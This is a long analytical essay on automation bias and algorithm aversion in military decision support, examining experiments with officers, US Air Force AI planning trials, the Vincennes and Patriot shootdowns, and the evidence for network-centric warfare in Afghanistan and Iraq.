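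The experiment also could not detect omission errors. In the rounds without advice, participants gave one answer and moved on, so they had no chance to overlook something because the system hadn't flagged it. A staff that relies on a COP may be at least as likely to make this kind of error as to accept a wrong label, because when the software misses a launcher, the map shows no label to question.

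### How serving personnel respond to AI

Experiments with serving personnel provide different evidence of aversion. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) describes a study he conducted with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. The Journal of Conflict Resolution published it online in July 2026 as *Black Box Warfare* (2026). According to the abstract, which Schneier (2026) reproduces in *AI for Military Support*, they built a replica of an AI system used in military targeting and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel.

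Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the AI system. The difference was especially clear when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage, but it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. Shereshevsky reports no evidence of automation bias and criticises legal scholars for assuming that commanders will approve a machine's recommendations without scrutiny.

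This is a large study of a relevant group, and it makes the assumption harder to defend as a general rule. But it measured whether people approved a strike, not whether they were right to. If the AI had wrongly identified a lorry as a launcher, refusing to strike it would be good judgement. People can also trust a machine less than a human and still trust it too much. If officers approved 70% of a system's proposed targets and 80% of those from human analysts, but only half of each set were valid, they would be less willing to follow the machine and would still approve many wrong targets.

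Participants in an experiment may also be more careful than they would be at work. A reader of Schneier's blog noted that the paper mentions reports from Gaza of operators approving suggestions from Lavender, an Israeli targeting system, in as little as 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues think early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably incorrect, and that Lavender's use reflected the confidence levels commanders were prepared to accept. If so, the behaviour of individual operators may matter less than their orders. An officer ordered to approve every target above a certain score may do so quickly without any personal bias towards machines.

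Senior American officers also seem selective about which AI they trust. For *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. Each officer rated their trust in a series of imaginary military technologies in a war against a major power. The technologies varied in nine ways, including precision, purpose and how many civilians their use would put at risk.

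On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was 0.70 for the most precise technologies and 0.59 for the least precise. It fell to 0.47 when the risk to civilians was greatest. Officers trusted systems that shared control with a person more than fully autonomous or manually operated ones. These answers suggest that officers don't defer to machines indiscriminately. One officer accepted that AI was a big part of the future but wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is", which is close to a definition of algorithm aversion.

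Lushenko told officers each system's precision and effects, then measured what they said about it. He didn't test whether they would follow wrong advice. In an operation, they would have to judge for themselves how precise the system was and how many civilians were present, perhaps from the system's own display. An officer who sincerely distrusts inaccurate AI can still follow a wrong label if he believes it is accurate.

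People may also ignore an aid. The Australian Army Research Centre's *Do AI-enabled decision support systems improve ethical choices on the battlefield?* describes experiments that put participants in realistic simulations and recorded their decisions about lethal force. The researchers concluded that people may not always consider an aid's data, contrary to what most researchers assume. Someone who ignores an aid won't follow its wrong advice, but won't benefit from its right advice either. Kahn and colleagues cite a real case in which correct data went unused, when the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

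### Air Force trials of AI planning tools

How much it matters that people reject machine advice depends on how good the advice is. The US Air Force has compared AI planning tools with human teams in a series of trials called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) quotes an officer who said the first trial showed that machine support could reduce decision time and improve the quality of decisions.

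The clearest benefit was speed. In the second trial, the tools made recommendations in under ten seconds and produced 30 times more options than teams working without them, according to the US Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*. The Royal Australian Air Force's summary, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed, accuracy*, describes the recommendations as comparably accurate. For the third trial, in September 2025, the US Air Force's *Human machine teaming in battle management* reports that the tools cut the time needed to produce workable options from minutes or tens of minutes to tens of seconds.

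Some evidence suggests better quality too. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that tools from about six companies competed in the third trial against military personnel from the United States, Canada and Britain. The problems included planning an airstrike, rerouting aircraft whose base had been damaged and protecting a disabled ship. At least one tool produced more options in less time than the humans and made fewer errors. The officer in charge of the programme said the best tools achieved 97% "viability and tactical validity".

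These results are promising, but they come largely from the organisation developing the programme, and the best of six tools will usually look better than a typical one. Some of the tools' mistakes were also obvious. TWZ's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* reports that the tools could still propose bad or nonsensical options that needed human supervision. Wrong plans that looked as good as the right ones would be more worrying. The published results compare machines' plans with people's, but don't include how often operators accepted a bad plan from a machine.

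A large number of options is also only useful if someone can choose between them. In the second trial, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. An officer who spent ten seconds on each of the 6,000 would need nearly 17 hours to read them, so in practice software would have to choose the few he saw. If 3% of the options were unsound, that would be 180 options, and his safety would depend heavily on how the software ranked them.

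Even so, if a tool is more accurate than its users, rejecting its advice can cause more errors than following it. Suppose an officer identifies 800 of 1,000 aircraft correctly and an aid identifies 950, and that their mistakes are unrelated. The aid would be right about 190 of the officer's 200 mistakes. If he accepts half of these corrections, he fixes 95. The aid would also be wrong about 40 aircraft that he had identified correctly, and if he follows it on one in ten of these, he adds 4 mistakes. He ends up with 109 mistakes, compared with 200 if he had worked alone and 50 if he had always followed the aid. Of the 109, 95 come from rejecting correct advice, though accepting a single wrong label could still do more harm if it led him to shoot down an airliner.

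## Two air-defence errors: USS Vincennes in 1988 and Patriot in 2003

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled flight to Dubai, and killed all 290 people on board. In March 2003 a US Army Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both of its crew. The Vincennes carried Aegis, a system of radar, computers and displays that tracks aircraft and guides missiles against them, and Patriot does a similar job on land. Both systems followed rules that people had written and did not use modern machine learning. The two cases are therefore poor evidence of how often today's software makes mistakes, but they show how crews behaved with real missiles and only minutes to decide.

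The evidence about the Vincennes is unusually good because Aegis recorded its data on tape, which doesn't depend on anyone's memory. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compares the tapes with the crew's testimony. Two of Fogarty's superiors, General George Crist and Admiral William Crowe, added comments. The US military was investigating itself, which is a reason for caution about the report's verdicts on blame.

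### Seven minutes on the Vincennes

The crew had reasons to expect an attack. An Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the Stark, the year before. Iran had just moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, a shared military and civilian airport, and intelligence reports had warned of an attack over the American holiday weekend. When Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, the Vincennes was already firing at Iranian gunboats. The flight also left 27 minutes later than any scheduled airline departure, so it didn't match the timetable in the ship's operations room.

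Times in the table are GMT, and distances are in nautical miles (1.85 kilometres).

| Time | Recorded range and altitude | On the ship |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 miles, 900 feet | The radar detects the aircraft after take-off |
| 06:50 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet | An operator reports a possible F-14, and one of the ship's guns jams |
| 06:51 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | The ship tells its headquarters that it will fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turns away |
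| 06:52 | 20 miles, 10,000 feet | The captain, Will Rogers, decides not to fire yet |
| 06:53 | 16 miles, 11,230 feet | An operator begins repeating the range and altitude on the voice network |
| 06:54:05 | About 12 miles, 12,370 feet | Rogers turns the firing key |
| 06:54:22 | 10 miles, 12,950 feet | The first of two missiles leaves the ship |
| 06:54:43 | 8 miles, 13,500 feet | The missiles hit |

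The report of an F-14 came from the ship's identification equipment, which sends a radio query that an aircraft's transponder answers with a code. Flight 655 sent an ordinary code that any aircraft can use, but the ship's identification supervisor saw a military code that American intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s. Fogarty concluded that this code could have come from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas. The supervisor had selected the airliner on his console as it left the airport and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. The airliner's symbol moved towards the ship, but his equipment kept querying the area around the airport because an operator had to move that area by hand. Atmospheric conditions that day could have carried a signal from the airfield to the ship.

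The supervisor announced a possible F-14 on the voice network, and another operator added the label to one of the large screens. Several people believed that the ship's signals intelligence team had also reported an F-14. The team denied this, though Fogarty thought it probably had made the report. If the denial was true, people counted one doubtful reading twice, an error that can also occur in fusion software.

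Flight 655 also failed to answer repeated warnings. On the military distress frequency, the ship's crew called it an "Iranian fighter" and later an "Iranian F-14", so an airline pilot would not have known they meant him. On the civilian frequency, they called an unidentified aircraft and gave its course and speed. Fogarty found the warnings ambiguous and thought the pilot was probably too busy with take-off and air traffic control to listen to the distress frequency. One officer told Rogers that the aircraft might be commercial, and Rogers raised his hand to show he had heard.

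### Why the crew reported a descent

The tapes show Flight 655 climbing from take-off until the missiles hit it. But in the last minute a petty officer, the tactical information coordinator, reported that it was descending and gaining speed. Three other crew members supported him, though Crowe noted that they may not have reached this conclusion independently. Rogers decided to fire about 20 to 30 seconds after the first report of a descent.

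The main display made the mistake hard to notice. Rogers and his senior officers watched four large screens that showed each aircraft's position and heading but could not show its altitude in real time. To find the current altitude, an officer had to check a console's text readout, which listed it among about a dozen other items. A single number also doesn't show whether an aircraft is climbing or descending. Flight 655 was climbing roughly 600 feet every 20 seconds, so an operator might read 11,400 feet at one glance and 12,000 at the next, and he had to remember the first figure to know that it was climbing.

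Fogarty suggested that the coordinator may have read out ranges that listeners took for altitudes, or may have confused the two numbers himself. The figures fit this explanation well. When Flight 655 was 12 miles away, it was at about 12,000 feet, so the two numbers were briefly almost the same before the range fell and the altitude rose. Anyone who took miles for thousands of feet would have thought the aircraft was descending 1,000 feet per mile, which is the rate that Crist says the coordinator reported. The coordinator also remembered the aircraft being at 10,000 feet when it was 10 miles away, but the tapes show 12,950 feet.

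This doesn't explain why some of the crew remembered altitudes of 6,000 or 7,000 feet. At least one of these memories probably came from after the missiles hit. The air control supervisor remembered 7,800 feet at a range of 6 miles, and Fogarty found that the aircraft passed through this altitude 33 seconds after impact, as it fell into the sea.

The track number is another possible source of confusion. The Vincennes first sent out Flight 655 over the ships' shared data link as track 4474, but another American ship, the Sides, reported it as 4131, and the Vincennes adopted that number. About three minutes later a British ship, HMS Manchester, sent out a friendly aircraft more than 100 miles away as 4474. Anyone who still looked up 4474 would have received the wrong aircraft's data. At 06:52 an operator opened the record for 4474 for five seconds, and it showed an aircraft at 11,900 feet and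 448 knots.

Fogarty found that the link never had two aircraft under one number at once, so he ruled out a mix-up of tracks. This shows what the software did, but a person could still have used the old number. The ship later reported Flight 655's speed as 445 knots, much closer to the friendly aircraft's 448 than to the airliner's own 385. But the same message gave its altitude as 7,800 feet, which matches neither aircraft's recorded altitude before the missiles hit, so the similar speeds may be a coincidence.

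A Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist who assisted the investigation emphasised stress and expectation. They thought the coordinator had become convinced he was watching an F-14 attack and had unconsciously distorted the data to fit, which they called "scenario fulfillment". Their explanation is compatible with his having confused range and altitude, because someone who expects an attacker to dive is less likely to question a falling number. The conditions were stressful. The ship made a full-rudder turn at 30 knots, books and equipment fell off desks, and the coordinator was eventually yelling his reports.

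The crew of the Sides, about 18 miles away, were following the same aircraft. Some of them thought it was carrying pilgrims, and one officer judged that it wasn't a threat. This suggests that the radar data alone didn't lead the crew of the Vincennes to mistake it for an F-14. The comparison can't separate the effects of stress and expectation, though, because the Sides was not in the gun battle and the aircraft was not heading for it.

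The crew's organisation also seems to have mattered. A 1992 thesis held by the Black Vault, an archive of declassified documents, explains the shootdown through organisational factors, as an alternative to studies of stress. Much in the investigation supports this view. Rogers had moved his best air-defence officer to a seat beside him, which left a less experienced officer in the post that would normally have provided a second check. The officer beside Rogers also had to talk to headquarters on the radio. He passed on the report of a descent without looking at his own readout, which would have shown a climb. He later testified that he had "no reason to doubt" the people who had told him.

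Crist and Crowe disagreed about how much the false descent mattered. Crist thought the final report may have been pivotal, but Crowe thought it unlikely that this one fact would have decided the outcome, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet and 9 miles away could still have attacked. Even without the F-14 label, local orders required American ships to treat every track from Iran as "unknown assumed enemy". Both men thought Rogers had acted reasonably on what he had been told.

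### The case for algorithm aversion

In their comparison of Army and Navy practice, Kahn and colleagues present the Vincennes as a case in which a bias against automation caused harm. Fogarty's opinions partly support this view. He wrote that Rogers might not have fired if the computer had been his only source of information. Rogers usually relied on his officers' spoken reports and seldom dealt with raw data, because others were better trained to read the consoles.

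But people can reject a machine's output only if they know what it is, and the crew seem to have believed that they were passing on what Aegis showed. An operator who saw the altitude rising and decided that the computer was wrong would be evidence of aversion, but the investigation describes no such operator. Kahn and colleagues also write that Aegis had identified the aircraft as civilian. Crowe contradicts this in his comments for the US Department of Defense, saying that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify types of aircraft. It supplied altitudes, speeds and codes, which people then interpreted.

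The F-14 label looks more like a result of excessive trust in equipment. The supervisor accepted a military code that appeared briefly on one indicator, although the main system recorded only the ordinary code. But the ordinary code was weak evidence against an F-14, because a fighter can send it too. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, also argue that some errors made under an unreasonable workload are not automation bias, even if contrary evidence was available. The officer beside Rogers had to follow a gun battle, a radio network and an approaching aircraft at once, and he deferred to his colleagues rather than to a machine. The report of a descent is therefore better described as a misreading of accurate data that spread because the crew trusted one another.

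The false picture also spread beyond the ship. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Crowe at first incorrectly told the public that the aircraft had been diving from between 7,000 and 9,000 feet and was outside its normal air corridor. His headquarters had far more time than the crew, but it depended on the crew's account until investigators could examine the tapes.

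Crowe later visited a mock-up of the system and concluded that the captain needed a way to separate crucial information from the rest. He recommended that the large screens show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Fogarty asked the Navy to consider adding altitude to the screens and to find a way to make the identification equipment follow the selected aircraft automatically. Crist wanted battle simulations to test how people performed under peak stress. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reports that the defence secretary, Frank Carlucci, promised changes to the displays and psychological testing for Aegis operators.

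The Navy also began a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS), which studied how crews make such decisions and how training and displays could help. A clear sign that Flight 655 was climbing would have let Rogers check the coordinator's report without leaving his seat. It would not have corrected the F-14 label, and Rogers might still have fired. New displays need testing on users, as Smallman and St. John's replay tool showed.

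### The Tornado and the F/A-18

A Patriot crew fired at a British Tornado after their display wrongly showed it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the Royal Air Force's inquiry. Shortly before midnight GMT on 22 March 2003, the Tornado had just begun its descent after a mission over Iraq. The crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when the symbol appeared, and it seemed to be coming straight at them. They queried it and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and their missile hit the Tornado at 17,938 feet.

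Patriot's software classified objects by their flight path and other characteristics, including whether they answered a query. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles covered many types from around the world, so they were broad enough to fit a Tornado descending towards its base. The inquiry concluded that they should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq.

In a hypothetical example, a battery sees 1,000 friendly flights for every real anti-radiation missile, and 10 of those flights have a dead transponder. If half of the 10 descend in a way that fits the criteria, the display will show five false missiles for every real one. If narrower criteria fit only one in 20 of the flights with dead transponders, it will show one false missile for every two real ones, provided the software still recognises all the real ones.

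The power supply to the Tornado's transponder had probably failed, and the crew may not have received a cockpit warning. Ground staff had found the transponder working before take-off, but investigators found no firm evidence that it had responded to any query during the mission. The crew could use the procedures for aircraft with a failed transponder only if they knew about the failure.

The Patriot battery could send encrypted queries, but it didn't have the codes for a simpler, unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft in Iraq used. The inquiry counted the missing codes as a contributory factor, but they seem less important if the Tornado's transponder had lost all power, because it could not have answered in either mode.

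The battery was also partly cut off from the wider air picture. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew had to contact their headquarters through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. The inquiry thought that a better view of the surrounding operation would have made them more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly. This supports the use of common operating pictures, since a second source of information could have corrected the software's mistake.

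The Army had taught Patriot crews to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system", according to the Ministry of Defence. The Register (2004) quotes a description of the troops as inexperienced and heavily reliant on technology. The inquiry called the crew fully trained, but criticised their training for concentrating on generic threats and doing too little to help them identify false alarms. If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, though waiting could have killed them if the target had been a real missile.

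The crew clearly made a commission error, but it is harder to say whether automation bias caused it, because the inquiry describes very little contrary evidence available to them within the minute. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the American investigation also found that the crew had followed their procedures and rules of engagement. On this account, most of the excessive trust was in the criteria, the training and the rules, and another crew could easily have done the same.

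Jovchevski and colleagues are more critical of the operators. Citing earlier work by Cummings, they write that Patriot operators followed the system's classifications even though they had noticed that some displays were wrong. They define strong automation bias as following the machine despite knowing of contrary evidence, and weak automation bias as following it without looking for such evidence. The crew that shot down the Tornado had a reason to hesitate if they had already seen false symbols that night, but the British summary doesn't mention any such warning. The evidence of strong automation bias is therefore better for Patriot crews in general than for this one.

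A Patriot also shot down a US Navy F/A-18 during the war. The Register reports that the pilot, Nathan White, was returning to the aircraft carrier Kitty Hawk and died instantly. This second loss makes it less likely that the Tornado's broken transponder was the only problem. Kahn and colleagues count both losses as cases in which Patriot misclassified a coalition aircraft.

In 2005 the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war. According to Kahn and colleagues' summary, the board found that several human and technical failures combined to cause the accidents, and that Patriot's displays, software and operating methods did not suit the mission. Critics also faulted the Army for relying on "rote drills" when crews needed practice in judgement.

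### Army and Navy practice

Patriot and Aegis both let crews identify aircraft themselves or leave this to the software, and either approve each launch or let the software fire unless someone stopped it. Kahn and colleagues argue that the Army and Navy used these options differently. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic firing Patriot's default because ballistic missiles leave little time to respond. The Navy assigned several sailors to identify each aircraft and taught them that equipment could fail.

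Keeping a person in charge of firing didn't prevent the Patriot errors. In at least some of the 2003 incidents, the system was in a semi-automatic mode and a person approved an attack on a misidentified aircraft. Kahn and colleagues quote a researcher who says that a semi-automatic system with badly trained staff is "de facto a fully automated system". That seems too strong as a general rule, since even a badly trained crew can sometimes refuse to fire. But a crew with one minute to decide, one source of information and instructions to trust it has little basis for refusing.

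The evidence that Army and Navy habits explain the two accidents is fairly weak. The Navy training manual that Kahn and colleagues quote dates from 1991, three years after the Vincennes shot down Flight 655, so it can't establish what the crew had learned. The two crews also faced different threats, 15 years apart. And both services used their systems successfully for decades, so a few disasters are weak evidence of which approach causes fewer errors overall.

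The accidents show that a crew can fail either by accepting a wrong track or by misreading a right one. Training that made crews more sceptical of their displays might have saved the Tornado by persuading the Patriot crew to wait. The officer beside Rogers doubted neither his display nor his colleagues. He needed instead to check what his colleagues told him against the number on his own console.

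## Networked warfare in Afghanistan, Iraq and a 2002 exercise

The Patriot crew might have recognised the Tornado if their battery had been properly linked to the wider air picture. In the 1990s, several American officers and officials claimed much more for such links. Cebrowski and Garstka (1998) argued in *Network Centric Warfare*, an article in a naval magazine, that a force could gain combat power by connecting its ships, aircraft and troops, rather than by improving each separately.

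*An Emerging Military Response to the Information Age* sets out the steps of network-centric warfare. Units share what they detect, so that every level of command has the same awareness of the situation. Commanders then turn this advantage into action, a step proponents call "speed of command". Finally, scattered units "self-synchronise", organising themselves for urgent tasks without waiting for orders. Alberts, Garstka and Stein add in their book *Network Centric Warfare* that self-synchronisation requires agreed rules as well as shared awareness. A platoon that sees on its display that its neighbour has stopped must already know whether to wait or to cover the gap.

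Admiral William Owens, a former vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, made a stronger claim in the title of his book, *Lifting the Fog of War*. He expected sensors and computers to remove most of a commander's uncertainty about the battlefield. This is much harder to achieve than an information advantage, because a side can know more than its enemy and still know very little. Control is a further step, since a commander could understand the battlefield without being able to shape it. World Politics Review's *The Persistent Temptation of Network-Centric Warfare* describes the promise as a battlefield that would be "legible" and, for well-prepared American forces, "malleable".

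Hammes, in *War Isn't A Rational Business*, replied to Cebrowski and Garstka in the same magazine. He read them as predicting dominance so total that enemies would have to submit, and pointed out that they supported this with studies of businesses. One of their ideas was "lockout", in which an early lead shuts out competitors, as when VHS beat Betamax. The analogy is weak because a firm that loses a market usually leaves it, whereas a losing army can hide, scatter or change its methods.

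The people using these networks could also read only so much information. Cummings and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that a network's usefulness rises with the square of the number of users, but they warn that each operator will receive more information.

### Millennium Challenge and Operation Anaconda

Millennium Challenge, a large American exercise in the summer of 2002, tested many of these ideas with a mix of live forces and computer simulation. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded the opposing force. The American side expected to learn a good deal from his communications, so he kept his forces off the radio and sent orders by motorcycle courier. He then attacked the American fleet with missiles and small boats and sank many of its ships in the simulation.

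Everything the American picture showed may have been correct, but staff could still draw the wrong conclusion from radio silence. If nine in ten attacks produced radio traffic beforehand, and days without an attack produced none, silence would cut the odds of an attack to a tenth of what they were, but if the enemy uses couriers, silence doesn't change the odds. An enemy who knows what the sensors can detect can therefore make the picture falsely reassuring without planting any false data.

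The organisers restored the ships and later restricted what Van Riper's side could do, and he gave up his command in protest. They had some reason to continue the exercise, because thousands of people had gathered to test other things, but the restrictions made the later American success much less informative. The sinking of the fleet isn't very strong evidence either, because it was one attack in one simulation and the losses depended on the programmers' assumptions about missiles and ships' defences. But it does show that the method of concealment was simple and that the American side hadn't prepared for it.

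In Operation Anaconda, in March 2002, American and Afghan troops attacked al-Qaeda and Taliban fighters in the Shahikot valley in eastern Afghanistan. Surveillance aircraft and other sensors had concentrated on this small area beforehand, but the defence analyst Stephen Biddle found in an account of the campaign that they had missed many of the enemy positions, which the troops discovered on contact. The fighters were on foot among rocks and caves, which made them far harder to find than tanks in a desert.

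American planners had expected a weaker force, mostly on the valley floor and likely to flee, but many fighters were on the high ground and stayed to fight. Most of the American deaths in the operation occurred on one mountain, Takur Ghar, after helicopters landed special forces close to enemy fighters. An aircraft crew had checked the peak earlier and seen no enemy activity. Because the crew could have missed fighters, it would have been safer to treat the peak as possibly occupied. The same applies to a stretch of road that looks empty on a COP.

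Anaconda is better evidence than the exercise of how much sensors can miss, because it was unscripted and the enemy had every reason to hide well. Surveillance still found some positions, though it missed many, and the troops would probably have been worse off without it. But the operation counts against the stronger claim that sensors can provide near-complete knowledge, because the Americans lacked such knowledge even in a small valley they had chosen and had time to study.

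### The bridge at Objective Peach

Objective Peach was the US Army's name for a four-lane bridge over the Euphrates, about 30 kilometres southwest of Baghdad. On 2 April 2003 an armoured battalion under Lieutenant Colonel Ernest Marcone captured it, and that night Iraqi forces mounted their largest counterattack of the war. People often cite the battle as a failure of networked warfare, because the battalion supposedly had no warning while distant headquarters had plenty of data.

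Tisserand's *Network Centric Warfare Case Study*, which the US Army War College completed in 2006, gives the most detailed account here, using interviews with Marcone and other officers. Marcone's battalion held the bridge by 4.30 in the afternoon. He expected to guard it for about four hours, until another brigade crossed on its way to Baghdad. But that brigade had taken a different route and become stuck, and nobody had told him.

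Marcone's tank carried Blue Force Tracking, a system in which equipped vehicles find their own positions by satellite and send them to one another. On his display, he saw the brigade leave its planned route and later turn back. He calculated from the distances that it wouldn't arrive until the next morning, so he changed his plan from a brief guard to a proper defence, with units up to 5 kilometres east of the bridge. By 6.15 two battalions were in position.

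Marcone had some warning, contrary to the claim that he had none. His own brigade received a report that an Iraqi commando brigade was approaching from the direction of Baghdad's airport, which he called "the best intelligence that I received during the war". Three brigades, two of them from the Republican Guard, attacked between about 8 in the evening and 5.30 the next morning. The report was right about one brigade, but a staff that assumed it was complete would have prepared for a much smaller attack.

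Marcone's own beliefs are less certain. According to Weapons and Warfare's *Objective Peach*, an unsigned history, he expected a major counterattack but changed his mind after several hours of small attacks, which he took as a sign that the Iraqis could do no more. They were probing for weak points while an armoured brigade assembled. If this is right, what he could observe of the enemy misled him for a time, and the tracker contributed little to his mistake. He kept his defensive positions anyway, which mattered more than his opinion.

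The poor enemy picture exposed the battalion to serious danger, but the battalion kept the bridge. Its night-vision equipment let it hit the Iraqis at long range, and artillery and aircraft destroyed much of the attacking force. The relieving brigade began to cross at about 8.45 a.m.

Tisserand may go too far in concluding that Marcone couldn't have made the decisions that saved the bridge without the tracker. A radio message from the delayed brigade would have served the same purpose, and a competent commander might have prepared for a counterattack anyway, since the bridge was obviously important. HistoryNet reports that Raad al-Hamdani, who commanded the Republican Guard south of Baghdad, called the bridge Iraq's Remagen, after the Rhine bridge that American troops captured in 1945. But long-range radio was unreliable that day, and the tracker gave Marcone several hours, which he used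 well.

### Friendly and enemy symbols on one map

Blue Force Tracking was accurate because friendly vehicles reported their own positions. Each equipped vehicle on the ground did so every five minutes or every 800 metres, so a moving vehicle was seldom far from its symbol if the link worked. The Army also knew it had issued about 1,200 trackers in the theatre, and could in principle notice when one stopped reporting. The enemy provides neither position reports nor a list of its vehicles, so somebody has to find each one, recognise it and pass on its position before it moves. An Iraqi column moving at 20 kilometres an hour could have covered the 30 kilometres from Baghdad to the bridge in an hour and a half, while the Joint Chiefs of Staff's later standard allowed a day for such data.

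On a shared map, though, a red enemy symbol looks as definite as a blue friendly one. Users also check the blue symbols much more often. An officer who drives past a friendly company and finds it where the map showed it has good reason to trust the friendly layer, and he may come to trust the whole map. He learns nothing from these checks about the enemy layer, which comes from different sensors and can be wrong every day without his finding out.

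Empty areas are even more misleading. Suppose an officer thinks there is a 50% chance that an enemy company is hiding in a wood, and his sensors would find such a company 40% of the time. They never report a company that isn't there. If the map shows nothing in the wood, the remaining chance is:

- Company present but not found: 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30.
- No company: 0.50.
- Probability that the company is there: 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.50) = 37.5%.

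Now suppose he assumes that the map shows 95% of friendly units and is just as good at showing enemy ones. The first line becomes 0.5 × 0.05, or 0.025, and the probability falls to about 5%. He sends a convoy past the wood, thinking the risk is about one in 20 when it is more than one in three.

It is hard to say how often this happened in Iraq, because the studies of the campaign didn't collect such estimates from officers. Even supporters of networked warfare accepted that the friendly and enemy layers differed in quality. Garstka told AFCEA, an association for military communications specialists, that the force had never had such a picture of itself, and described a 10- to 100-fold improvement in information. But he admitted that the locations of enemy forces were unclear, because the pictures of friendly and enemy forces were on different networks. An improvement of that size in locating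 one's own vehicles is very little evidence of how well one knows the enemy.

The connections also favoured headquarters over the battalion. The version of the tracker in Iraq could send friendly positions to the Army's classified command network but could not receive data from it. Senior staffs could therefore see Marcone's position better than he could see anything on their network. Putting both layers on one screen would have given him more information, but it would also have made it easier to mistake the quality of one layer for that of the other.

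### Evidence that the networks helped

Tisserand's volume is part of a study that largely confirmed its hypothesis that better sensors, links and information systems had made the Army's V Corps more effective in 2003. The study included interviews and a survey of 539 officers, and most of its examples show the technology helping with practical problems. When the Army captured a damaged bridge at Al Kifl, engineers sent video to specialists in the United States, who worked out how much weight the bridge could still carry. Troops who went to relieve a cavalry unit at As Samawah used the tracker to communicate over distances that their other equipment couldn't cover. Supply convoys used a similar system to request medical evacuation, which they couldn't have done otherwise.

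There are reasons to discount some of this. Cebrowski directed the Office of Force Transformation, the Pentagon office that sponsored the study, and had already called progress in Afghanistan and Iraq "most encouraging" in his foreword to the office's *The Implementation of Network-Centric Warfare*. Officers' approval of a system is also weak evidence that it improved their decisions, as the Navy's display experiments showed. And the Iraqi army was so much weaker that the Americans would very probably have won with older equipment. The claim that a convoy with wounded soldiers could call for help is much more convincing than the claim that the network explains the speed of the victory.

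Tisserand also records failures in tracking supplies. Radio tags on containers were supposed to show logistics staff where supplies were, but soldiers repacked many loads in transit without rewriting the tags, so the system showed supplies for one unit that were meant for another. Sandstorms and enemy attacks then disabled all thirteen of the corps support command's tag readers within two weeks. The division's support command had received only 19 of the 384 tracking devices it expected. A picture of friendly forces can therefore be wrong too, particularly about anything that people must update by hand.

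A comparison between units with and without networks should be better evidence than one army's success. In *Networked forces in stability operations* (2007), RAND, a research institute that works for the US military, compared three units that served in the same part of northern Iraq between 2003 and 2005. The 101st Airborne Division had only limited digital communications. The other two, both Stryker brigades (named after their armoured vehicles), had a full set of digital networks and command systems.

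RAND asked whether the networks gave the brigades an information advantage, and then whether that advantage made them more effective. Separating the two questions was sensible because a unit can have better information and still fail to use it. Having two Stryker brigades also helps, because they can be compared with each other. If they had differed from each other as much as either did from the 101st, something other than the network would probably explain most of the results.

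However, the three units served at different times, and the insurgency changed between them. The later units could learn from the earlier ones, and the insurgents were learning too. A division is also several times larger than a brigade. An earlier RAND study avoided some of these problems by comparing a Stryker brigade with a light infantry brigade in Army training exercises. The Stryker brigade did much better, but it also had armoured vehicles and more reconnaissance troops, so the difference can't be attributed to the network alone. The cleanest test would be to give the same brigade the same task with its network on and off, against a different opponent each time so that neither side could learn from the last attempt.

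### Overconfidence or gaps in coverage?

H. R. McMaster, an American general who later became national security adviser, thinks the main mistake was to assume that knowledge would be available. He calls this a "vampire fallacy" because it returns about once a decade however often people refute it. In the Small Wars Journal version of his argument, he describes a 1990s belief that technology had moved war from uncertainty to certainty, and that American forces would have "Dominant Battlespace Knowledge". Current claims that AI gives decision advantage may deserve the same suspicion, though they need separate evidence.

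McMaster traces the belief partly to the Gulf War of 1991. In a talk reported by History News Network, he argued that the US had beaten an inept and unmotivated enemy and drawn false confidence from the victory. He also thought the armed forces had wrongly applied to land warfare the methods that gave them dominance at sea and in the air. Fighters in a town are harder to pick out than ships at sea because they are surrounded by thousands of other people.

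Much of McMaster's criticism is about strategy more than displays. The U.S. Army commentary *Thinking clearly about the future of warfare* similarly argues that the theory reduced war to a targeting exercise and left war plans unprepared for political realities. In the McKinsey interview *How militaries learn and adapt*, McMaster says the US at first failed to think through a sustainable political outcome in either Afghanistan or Iraq. Even a perfect map of Iraqi tanks in April 2003 couldn't have supplied one. This is a good objection to the belief that knowing where the enemy is gives control over a war, but it doesn't show that staffs misread their screens.

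Defenders of the networks can reply that the problem was missing equipment. StrategyPage reproduces a request from the 3rd Infantry Division, which included Marcone's battalion, for drones at division and brigade level and for long-range satellite links that worked on the move. Tisserand also supports this view, noting that the Army's main communications system for headquarters could be set up only after stopping, which a fast advance seldom allowed, and that brigade radios worked poorly over the distances between units. On this view, Marcone would have known about all three brigades if he had had more drones and bandwidth.

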